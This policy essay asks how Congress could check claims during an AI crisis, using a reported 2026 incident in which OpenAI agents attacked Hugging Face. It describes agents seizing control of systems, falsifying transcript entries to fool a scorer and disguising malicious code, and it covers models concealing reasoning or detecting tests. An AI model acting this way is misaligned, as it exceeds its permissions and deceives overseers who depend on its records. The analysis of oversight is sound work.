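The investigators also searched for agents that had tried to warn a person. They found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

OpenAI's report is the only source on the company's own conduct. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the test and to agents using a message board, and OpenAI says the employees on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Eight days later, the company found that agents had taken administrative control of the software involved, and took that software offline. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the next day the agents set up the board for the Hugging Face attack. The company says the board's significance was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response.

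That may be true, but nobody outside has checked it. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike worked for OpenAI and its lawyers. The blog post *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) praises the investigators' report but criticizes OpenAI's for saying little about decision-making or safety culture. The investigators could not cover those subjects because their agreement excluded them.

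### When the records are false

Agents had deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts to show a command or result that differed from the real one. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The agents' stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, and there was little sign that they wanted to deceive people. But the investigators could not rule out subtler falsifications, which would be harder to find.

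The investigators found the falsified entries only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. If they had stopped after the second visit, a committee could have received a careful report that wrongly treated every transcript as accurate.

The way they read the transcripts adds to the doubt. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that a competent person would not have made, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol reported the episode without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that their AI readers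 were lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed any lies.

Agent transcripts are still useful. The investigators could match nearly all of a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them, which would have been difficult if falsification had been widespread. But a legislature should not base an emergency power on a transcript alone. Investigators can compare the transcript with records that the agents could not reach, such as the victim's. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its own analysis, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's agents would have found it much harder to alter that evidence after Hugging Face shut them out.

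OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the day after agents had gained enough control to edit it. The investigators thought important changes were unlikely, but a copy made on 13 July would have removed the doubt. The investigators could also have used another developer's model, or an open model on their own computers, to reread the most important passages.

### Access by invitation

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argued in September that the only people to examine the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports their case for a government investigator. Senator Blumenthal asked in a letter whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood any information, why it had limited the dates, and when it had told its board's safety committee about the incident (Office of Senator Blumenthal,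 2026).

The investigators had anticipated some of this criticism. They wrote that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they were aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They said these concerns had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. They also noted that OpenAI had readily answered questions, supplied more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and invited them back when they said the evidence was incomplete.

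OpenAI's cooperation roughly tripled the share of the activity that the investigators could see, and a company determined to hide the truth would probably not have helped them measure what was missing. But OpenAI never extended the investigation's dates to cover May or the takeover of its own systems, the periods that might embarrass its managers most. Investigators who need to be invited to examine the next incident have a reason to accept such limits. When Painter, METR's president, testified to the Senate in September, he could give members the investigation's findings but could not tell them what had happened outside its scope.

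OpenAI also received the findings weeks before Congress did. The investigators sent the company a first report on 1 August, three days after they began, a second on 7 August, and a nearly final version on 19 August. Comments and redactions took another week, so the public and Congress did not see the findings until 26 August. Three weeks later, Cotra was due to share an hour with two other speakers at a private briefing for senators, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

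This narrower, quicker kind of inquiry took 28 days. A full inquiry, which METR had said could take weeks or months, would also cover the training data and might involve retraining a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. The report of 1 August is the best guide to what a legislature could get within a week. Members would have read that many agents had cooperated in the attack, with a warning that it was too early to draw confident conclusions.

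Future investigations may be harder. Blumenthal's letter notes that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September, as "less monitorable", and that the model showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it detected that it was being watched. Investigators in July relied heavily on agents' written reasoning. If later models write down less of their reasoning, or do so less honestly, the same six days would reveal less about motive.

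### What a red team can add

The investigators could not say whether the agents would have done something worse, because the question was out of scope and they had no access to the main model. A red team could have tried to find out by running the model in similar situations, with more valuable targets or clearer instructions to stop, and seeing how far it went. In an AI crisis, that would be the most direct test of a claim about how bad things could get. OpenAI, or whichever company was under investigation, would have to keep the model in a secure place where testers could reach it, instead of sealing it off completely.

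How long independent testing takes depends on the question. The UK AI Security Institute found a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. METR had several weeks with GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in 2025, and also received some of the model's full reasoning and the company's answers to background questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which examined the agents that companies use internally, covered February and March 2026 and came out in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. The report listed 44 incidents, according to The Decoder, and METR (2026) graded them by how far an agent had knowingly overstepped its limits and how hard it had tried to avoid detection.

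A quick test is therefore most likely to answer a narrow question about ability, such as whether a model can get past a particular defence. Questions about how a model would choose to behave take longer, and they have become harder to answer because models often suspect that they are in a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.)

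Suppose a red team gives a model 100 chances to disable its monitoring, and it never does so. If the model detected no sign of a test, this would be good evidence that it would behave the same way in real use. If it detected signs of a test nearly every time, it might have behaved well only because of them, as a restaurant might clean up only because an inspector phoned ahead. The red team would see the same result in both cases.

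A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less when the test finds a danger. If the model breaks into the test network, it has the skill to do so, whatever it believed about the exercise. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model could have held back. Lawmakers should therefore give more weight to a red team that reports a danger than to one that reports finding none. The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often this changed what it did.

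Testers have some ways to deal with a model's suspicion that it is being tested. They can build tests from records of real work, or compare the model's behaviour when it mentions a test with its behaviour when it doesn't. If they have access to the model's internal workings, they can also suppress the signals that accompany this suspicion. When Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its misbehaviour rose somewhat. Outsiders rarely get that access. Apollo Research, a testing group, had a few days with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The model spoke so often of being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. A red team with only days to report should also be free to say that it could not reach a conclusion.

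### Licensed private verifiers

Andrew Freedman and Gillian Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knew of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them otherwise. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent checks on AI.

The draft Great American AI Act would create licensed private verifiers. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published the draft with four other House members on 4 June 2026. It would cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and set penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or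 federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in favour of the bill, explains that supporters want private verifiers instead of a larger CAISI because nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe, and because small groups such as METR and Apollo do the strongest independent work. The bill would give such groups a legal position in place of the access they now have to negotiate. California's legislature advanced a similar framework for verifiers in SB 813, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. In July, six House members from both parties also proposed independent security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, as Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident,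 lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported.

In a crisis, a verifier's main advantage would be already knowing the company's systems. METR's team spent much of its time finding out which records existed and what was missing from them, which a resident verifier should know on the first day. But the power to block a release would not have helped in July, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model. A half-yearly report to CAISI would also leave Congress waiting for an executive agency to pass on the findings.

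Much would depend on who chose and paid the verifiers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Ordinary auditors, whom the factories chose and paid, regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution.

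AI is much harder to measure than smoke, so the effect might be smaller, but the remedy would be easy to copy. Developers would pay a fee into a common fund, and a public body would assign the verifier. That body should not be the Commerce Department alone, because the department could then reward verifiers that supported its account.

The draft also has a political drawback, because it would override state laws on AI development for three years. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised its attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that it did not justify overriding those laws.

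### A federal accident investigator

Arnold and Llerena would rather have a public investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aircraft and other transport accidents. It could compel documents and testimony, and bring in groups like METR as partners. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only when an incident met clear criteria, and would investigate only that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take the lead so that a company didn't face several inquiries at once.

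A recent accident shows how such a board can check an executive's account. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The next day President Trump suggested that diversity policies at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) might be to blame. The NTSB briefed reporters on basic facts within days. Forty-one days after the crash, it published a preliminary report with urgent recommendations about a helicopter route that passed too close to a runway's approach path. Almost a year after the crash, its final conclusions faulted the FAA for where it had put the route. The board contradicted both the president's suggestion and a federal agency, but it could not have done so with any authority in the first week.

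The NTSB has two legal protections that an AI investigator would need. No other official can require the board to get its testimony approved before sending it to Congress. And people suing for damages cannot use the board's accident reports as evidence, so companies have less reason to fear cooperating. The second protection would be valuable for AI, because a company that expects lawsuits will want to keep investigators' questions narrow. Liu reports that an advocacy group sued OpenAI on 29 September over the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

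The president nominates the NTSB's five members, though no more than three may come from one party and the Senate must confirm them. President Trump removed a Democratic member in May 2025. The board is more independent than CAISI but not free of executive influence. It also relies on manufacturers and airlines for technical help, and an AI board would depend on developers even more, at least until it hired its own specialists. Setting one up would probably take a year or more after Congress passed the law.

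### A team that works for the legislature

Congress could instead keep a team on a standing contract, through GAO or another support agency. The contract would settle fees, conflicts of interest, security checks and confidentiality in advance, so the team could start within a day. House of Commons committees already hire specialist advisers by the day, and Parliament could build on that arrangement.

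Investigators would cost less than the computing they use. At GAO's average of about $270,000 a year per employee, three specialists would cost about $62,000 for four weeks, although AI experts may well charge several times as much. METR's team used about $400,000 worth of AI in six working days. A legislature therefore needs its own computing budget, or its investigators would have to accept free help from the company they were investigating.

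Hiring a team by contract does not give it the right to enter a developer's offices. Congress would have to create that right by law, with a trigger such as a request for emergency powers. Congress's own agents cannot enforce laws, so a court would have to act against a company that refused entry. The same law could require developers to keep a list of where their logs and models are, which would save the team some of the time METR lost.

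Choosing the team could be the hardest part politically. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has funded much work on AI risk. Few people have the skills, and many of them have worked for developers or taken money from donors with strong views on AI. Congress could hire two teams with different backgrounds and let the leaders of both parties approve the list. Critics would find it harder to dismiss findings that both teams shared, and any disagreements would show members of Congress which facts were still in doubt.

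| Design | Who would pay | Who would choose the checkers | Who would hear first | Likely result in five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, July–August 2026 | METR, with free AI use from OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | A first report without confident conclusions |
| Licensed verifiers | Developers, preferably through a common fund | A public body, ideally at random | CAISI | Basic facts, from people who know the systems |
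| Accident investigator | Taxpayers | The president and the Senate | The board, then the public | Basic facts and evidence secured |
| Standing team | The legislature | Leaders of both parties | Named committees | Basic facts, and a check on the executive's reasoning |

The legislature's standing team looks like the best choice for informing a vote on emergency powers, because it is the only option that neither the executive nor a developer would select or pay. An accident investigator would be better at finding causes over the following year. The two could share evidence, provided the legislature's team could copy the original records instead of relying on the investigator's summary.

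A separate rule should set the order in which people receive the findings. A developer should be able to point out factual errors and mark details that would help an attacker, but it doesn't need 25 days to do so. The team could send its draft to the company and to the committee's senior members from both parties at the same time, and give the company 24 hours to comment. Before voting, members would then see what the company wanted to remove.

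## Would lawmakers use independent advice if they had it?

A standing team could give members its findings before a vote, but nobody could make members read them. Congress may lack the will to use expertise more than it lacks expertise. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that Congress could pay for more expertise but doesn't seem to want to. R Street's *Republicans' cognitive dissonance about Congress* put committee staff at 33% below the 1994 level, and the support agencies have shrunk too. Members made those cuts themselves, and most members did not read the intelligence estimate on Iraq.

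In field experiments, legislators changed their positions when a nonpartisan source briefed them on bills that didn't divide the parties much, which gives some grounds for optimism. A vote on an AI emergency power would be a harder test. Independent advice would probably change few votes, though a few may be enough to decide a close one.

### How the parties cite science

Furnas, LaPira and Wang compared the research that the two parties cite in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025). They searched 49,345 congressional committee reports (since 1995) and hearing records (since 2001). Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite a scientific paper as those from Republican-controlled ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its documents contained about 196 more citations of science over the next two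 years, so the subjects each committee covers probably don't explain the whole gap.

The parties also cite different papers. They had only 5–6% of all cited papers in common, compared with the 12–13% the researchers would have expected if party made no difference. Many papers had only one citation, so the parties could not have shared them. Among papers with at least two citations in congressional documents, the overlap was still only 31%, compared with the 59% expected by chance. A left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank cited 62 papers between them in publications on the minimum wage, and only one of those papers was cited by both.

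Citations are an imperfect measure of use. A staffer may cite a paper to defend a decision the chair has already made, or learn a lot from a briefing and cite nothing. Republicans might also rely on other kinds of evidence, although Furnas and colleagues found no sign of this in a preliminary check of who testifies at hearings.

Their survey of about 3,500 political professionals, including congressional staff, bears more directly on whom members would believe. It found that 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. A panel of eminent scientists would therefore start with some trust from most people in both parties, though the majority would be much smaller among Republicans.

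AI research may be especially weak common ground between the parties. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) found that both parties cited the same computer-science papers only 20–25% as often as chance would predict. The papers both parties did cite tended to be older, perhaps because agreement comes after evidence has built up. In an AI crisis the evidence would be a few days old, so members would have to rely on their trust in whoever presented it.

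### Briefings that changed positions

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, tested whether briefings from a trusted staffer influence legislators. In a southern state legislature, a staffer for the Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs, offered one-to-one briefings to 76 members, all of whom agreed to meet. The staffer briefed each member on four bills picked at random from a set of 16, explaining the problem each bill addressed, the existing law and the cost, and left a printed summary. Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others.

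One of the bills contained a serious drafting error, and the staffer told members about it in briefings. Of the members who weren't briefed on that bill, 93% voted for it, and support was about 17 percentage points lower among those who were. This is only one bill, which Zelizer singled out after the fact, but the result suggests that a briefing can make members more cautious as well as more supportive.

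The sponsor had corrected the error by the time of the vote, but some of the briefed members apparently still withheld their support. This is a danger in an AI crisis, where early reports often turn out to be wrong, because a briefing could keep influencing votes after the briefers had changed their minds.

Legislators care who briefs them. For *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) returned to the same legislature and had a staffer and a citizen lobbyist give the same information to different members. The staffer raised support for the bills by about four percentage points, after adjustment for differences between the bills. The lobbyist had no detectable effect, despite being well known at the legislature and meeting nearly every member on the list. Three more experiments, with lobbyists for colleges in a northern state, found no effect either.

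Executives respond to evidence too. In one of two experiments in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), 764 Brazilian local government officials, mostly mayors, could give up lottery tickets for a trip to the United States in exchange for the results of a study on early-childhood programmes. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw the results generally moved their own estimates towards them, but about a quarter didn't change theirs.

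The second experiment measured what mayors did. The researchers invited a random selection of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. After 15 to 24 months, 32% of the municipalities that had not been invited were using such letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used them by 10 percentage points.

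### From calm conditions to a crisis

These experiments were easier tests than an emergency vote. Only six of Zelizer's 16 bills reached the floor, and only the flawed one drew any votes against. Cosponsoring a bill for veterans and sending out letters about tax both carry little political risk. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change US senators' positions on something as contentious as Obamacare. The Brazilian mayors could also act alone and had more than a year to do it, whereas a legislator in an AI crisis would need to win a majority within days.

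Time would also limit the number of briefings. The staffer saw 74 members in three weeks, or about five each working day. At that pace, one briefer could see about 20 members between Monday and Thursday, and reaching all 535 members of Congress in that time would take about 27 briefers. Starting with the members whom others follow would be more practical. According to the Niskanen Center's *policymakers follow informed expertise*, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues and change their own positions when those colleagues do.

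The closest experiment to a hurried vote took place in New Mexico, where the legislature met in a special session in the summer of 2008 to consider the governor's spending proposals. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson polled 10,690 residents and gave a random half of the legislators the results for their districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. So new information can change real votes at short notice, but this information was about what voters wanted. In an AI crisis, a poll showing that the public was frightened might well have more influence than a finding that the danger was doubtful.

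A crisis could also make members more open to advice. Few would have a settled position on an emergency power they had only just heard of, and by late 2026 AI had not split Congress cleanly along party lines. Solender (2026) reported that September, in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their joint AI bill. That openness might not last long once a president publicly demanded the power.

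### Why members might ignore a finding

In 2027, with a Republican president and Democratic majorities in both chambers, both parties might prefer not to hear that the evidence was weak. Republicans would be under pressure to support President Trump's request out of party loyalty. Democrats would have more reason to question it, but many had just campaigned for stronger control of AI and could find it awkward to vote against a power to shut down dangerous systems.

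Members may also fear being blamed for delay. If they grant a power that turns out to be unnecessary, the harm is likely to be gradual and hard to trace to anyone's vote, but if they wait and a hospital network goes down, everybody will know whom to blame. Voters were already paying attention to AI. In NBC's November 2026 exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*).

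The Gulf of Tonkin vote shows how little one doubting lawmaker may achieve. An anonymous informant urged Senator Wayne Morse to look into the logbooks of the destroyer Maddox. Morse questioned the official account, but only Senator Ernest Gruening joined him in voting no. Both men lost their seats in 1968. Other issues contributed, but being right about the attack evidently did not protect them.

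When experts disagree, a member can choose the one with the most convenient answer. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held with AI executives and academics in April 2026. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, didn't think AI would kill anyone present but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Members learned what each expert expected, but to choose between them they would have needed to know which facts the experts agreed on and where their assumptions differed.

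Companies would meanwhile be offering their own briefings. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic a combined $6 million, according to Transformer. The total, $48.5 million, is slightly more than OTA's last annual budget of about $45 million in today's money, although much of the lobbying had nothing to do with AI. Camp and colleagues put total spending on professional lobbyists in Congress at more than $3 billion a year.

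The experiments in which lobbying failed are only mildly reassuring. They tested the effect of facts from a veterans' advocate and from colleges, not the effect of campaign donations or years of access to senior staff. In an AI crisis, the developer would also have evidence that nobody else had, which would make its briefing harder to turn down.

### When a few votes decide

Advice can matter without persuading most members. On 22 June 2017, Senate Republicans released a bill to replace much of the Affordable Care Act. Four days later the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the support agency that estimates what bills would cost, reported that the bill would leave 22 million more people without health insurance by 2026. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, cited the analysis that evening and said she would vote against taking up the bill. The next day, the party's leaders postponed the vote.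 A month later the last version failed by 51 votes to 49, with three Republicans opposed.

The CBO's estimate was not the only cause, since Senator John McCain, one of the three, objected mainly to the rushed process. But it gave a member of the president's party a respectable reason to oppose the bill, and it arrived in time for the vote. The House had passed its version in May by 217 votes to 213 without waiting for an updated estimate. The CBO could work so quickly on the Senate bill partly because it had already studied the House bill.

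The Senate's rules would give a few members similar influence over an AI emergency bill, because most bills need 60 votes to end debate. In a letter of 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats in the new Senate. In that case, a bill granting a power that every Republican supported would still need 16 Democratic votes. If a finding persuaded a handful of Democrats to insist on a narrower bill, they could change the law.

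Written dissent can also change who gets blamed afterwards. In the 2008 Democratic presidential primary, Hillary Clinton ran against Barack Obama, who had opposed the Iraq war, and had to defend her 2002 vote for it. Reporters asked whether she had read the full intelligence estimate. This scrutiny came far too late to affect the war, but a member who expects the same question in five years has a reason to read the next finding, if it is short and everyone knows it was available.

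### What Congress tried in 2026

In 2026 Congress did more to hear from experts than to hire them. On 16 September Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, held a private briefing for senators from both parties. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI; Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution on AI; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators. They had an hour, and according to The Next Web nobody from a major AI developer was due to speak.

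A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Tegmark called for an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, in an interview with Cirrone (*MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, 2026).

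Advisers invited by one member can be right, but members on both sides are unlikely to rely on them. A senator who opposed the ban could reasonably suspect that Sanders had chosen speakers who would argue for it. Zelizer's briefings had the most effect on legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's bills, even though the staffer worked for a caucus and endorsed nothing. A briefing from a committed advocate would probably divide members more.

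Cotra's part of the hour was the easiest for both parties to accept, because senators could compare her account of what the agents did with the published investigation. Forecasts of what AI may do to humanity are harder to check. Sanders could have invited a Republican co-host to choose one of the speakers, and left for another day proposals such as the pause in AI development that Axios had expected to come up.

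Senators can ask basic questions more freely without cameras. But when Senator Chuck Schumer organised nine closed AI Insight Forums in 2023, technology executives spoke at length to senators and the Senate released no comprehensive record, so outsiders could not test the executives' claims. Hickok and Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, think the secrecy contributed to the failure of later AI bills, while Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. A private session followed by a published page of findings would keep most of the frankness and give outsiders something to check.

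Several senators wanted a permanent forum on AI. Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper, also a Democrat, proposed one in November, while Senate Democrats were debating how to set rules quickly in the next Congress (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership, offered a rival plan for a bipartisan committee drawn from both chambers and mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

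In his letter, Hickenlooper asks for a committee with "power and resources" but doesn't mention technical staff or how the parties would divide the seats. He also recommends the committee as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". That argument may persuade fellow Democrats, but it would give Republicans a reason to distrust whatever the committee found.

Two past congressional committees are better models. A House committee on modernising Congress, which ran from 2019 to 2022, had equal numbers of members from each party and needed a two-thirds majority to make recommendations. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, set up in 1946, had expert staff and a legal right to full and current information from the government's nuclear agency. Critics came to see it as too protective of the nuclear industry, which is a risk for any committee that works closely with the people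 it oversees.

### Advice that is harder to ignore

Leaders of both parties should be able to request a finding jointly, and joint requests should get priority. A joint request would make it harder for members to dismiss the answer as the other side's research. Each party's leader should also keep the right to ask alone, so that a majority that fears the answer can't block the question. The team should brief both parties together where possible. In another of Zelizer's experiments, group discussion among legislators seemed to reduce partisan division over bills.

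The finding should fit on one page and reach every member in writing before the vote. Congress could also let members object when a bill on emergency AI powers comes without the finding. Members have been able to do this since 1995 for many bills that lack an official estimate of the costs they impose on states, and the chamber must then vote if it wants to proceed. Under a similar rule for emergency AI powers, a majority could still go ahead without the finding, but it would have to do so on the record.

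Advisers should state their confidence in numbers where they can. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The officer responsible for the phrase later said it meant odds of about three to one against, but it read as mild encouragement. For the example of the escaped AI system, a finding delivered on Thursday might look like this:

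| Question | Finding | Confidence | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system copy itself? | Yes. The developer's logs match the cloud company's records. | 85% | Signs that somebody altered either set of records |
| Is the copy still running? | Nobody knows. | No estimate | Records that two cloud companies have promised for Friday |
| Would the requested power stop it? | No. The order would bind the developer, but the copy is on another company's computers. | 90% | An amendment covering cloud companies |

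The team should send any correction to everyone who received the original, with the change at the top. If the Friday records showed that the copy had stopped running, members would need to know before they voted.

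## When is a check worth the delay?

A finding can reach members within days only if somebody arranged the people, contracts and access long before the crisis. That preparation takes months or years, but a legislature can do it in calm times without holding up an emergency vote. The delay that matters in a crisis is the hours or days the check itself takes.

On 16 September 2026 Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. The bill would have required developers of advanced AI to build in a way to shut it down. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better first, and proposed a bipartisan committee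 to study the risks. Kennedy refused because another study could delay action. But the Senate was not acting during an emergency, so waiting for a study with a firm deadline would probably have done little harm.

In an emergency, a check that takes less than a day is often worth the wait. If lawmakers first grant a narrow temporary power, they can usually wait two or three days for a check. Both estimates assume that the check seldom rejects a true account, which matters more than its speed.

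### Months to prepare, days to use

| Option | Time to set up | Time to a first answer in a crisis | Claims it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revived OTA, or a larger GAO team | Probably a year or more for OTA; GAO's team exists now | About a day on a bill's wording; two or three days on a forecast | Whether the power would help; the reasoning about how bad things could get | Cannot see the developer's logs |
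| Cleared technical staff | About five months for a new clearance, plus hiring | About a day, once the executive agrees to share | Secret evidence on severity, on cause and on whether the danger continues | The executive decides what they read |
| AI safety institute briefing | The institutes exist now; months to pass a duty to brief | One or two days, if testers already know the model | How bad it could get, from what the system can do | Part of the executive |
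| Mandatory incident reports | Months to pass a law; years if an agency must write the definitions | 1 to 15 days under the main AI rules | None alone, but others can test the dated account of what happened | The developer writes them |
| Independent investigators and red teams | Months for a standing contract and a law on access; a year or more for an accident board | Hours for a narrow test; about five days for basic facts; a month for motives | What happened, what caused it, how bad it could get | The developer controls access unless a law guarantees it |

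Nearly every short time in the table depends on earlier preparation. For example, when Hugging Face responded to the July break-in, it had a complete log of the attackers' actions and used AI agents to analyse it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that it reconstructed the timeline and listed the stolen credentials in hours rather than the usual days. The outside investigators at OpenAI needed three visits over two and a half weeks, largely because they first had to find out which records existed.

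The comparison slightly favors Hugging Face, because its staff knew their own systems and did not have to explain why the agents had attacked. Still, it suggests that a team with complete logs could check the basic sequence of events within a day.

Some proposed laws would keep Congress waiting much longer than that. Under Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a developer would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about an incident. For the most serious incidents, the department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. If a developer discovered an escape on a Monday, members might not hear of it until Wednesday of the following week, after they had voted.

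### How fast legislatures move

A five-day timetable for an emergency power is realistic, and some legislatures have moved faster.

| Law | First formal step | Passed | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's bank-rescue law | The cabinet approved it on Monday 13 October 2008 | Friday 17 October, by both chambers | End of 2009 at first, later extended |
| US Protect America Act | A senator introduced it on 1 August 2007 | 4 August; the president signed it the next day | 180 days |
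| UK Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act | Ministers presented it on 12 April 2025 | The same day, by both Houses | None |

The German law let the government guarantee up to €400 billion of banks' debts during the financial crisis. In the American case, the George W. Bush administration wanted to intercept without a warrant foreigners' communications that passed through equipment in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 110-55, the Protect America Act of 2007* gives the dates of the votes. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the administration wanted the change to be permanent, but Congress approved it for six months.

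Britain's steel law passed even faster. The Chinese owners of British Steel were in dispute with the government over the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, which are very hard to restart once they go cold. On Friday 11 April ministers recalled Parliament from its Easter break, and the Commons met at eleven the next morning. The official record, Hansard's *House of Commons* (2025), shows that the bill had its first reading that day, with its main debate set for the same day. It passed both Houses unopposed by early evening, according to LBC's *Parliament approves emergency powers to take control of Scunthorpe steelworks* (2025).

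Members of Parliament had very little time to read the bill. The government published the draft shortly before the debate began and did not explain why it had no expiry date, according to the encyclopaedia article *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* also objected that the Act contained "disguised legislation", which escapes parliamentary scrutiny. But the main factual claim was fairly easy to test, because the plant's workers and suppliers knew how much raw material it had left. In an AI crisis, the people with comparable knowledge might all work for the developer.

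### How fast AI incidents move

OpenAI's agents took about five days to break into Hugging Face, roughly as long as the German and American laws took to pass. According to OpenAI, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July 2026 and compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Once they could run code on one part of those systems, they took less than 13 hours to gain full control of several clusters of servers, as Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's account. Even a law passed as quickly as Britain's would probably have come too late to stop that last stage.

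Waiting does harm only if the requested power would prevent harm in the meantime. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, which had been over for a week, and began to contain the agents' activity on its own systems that day. If Congress had been considering a shutdown power on 21 July, taking a day to check the company's account would probably have done very little harm.

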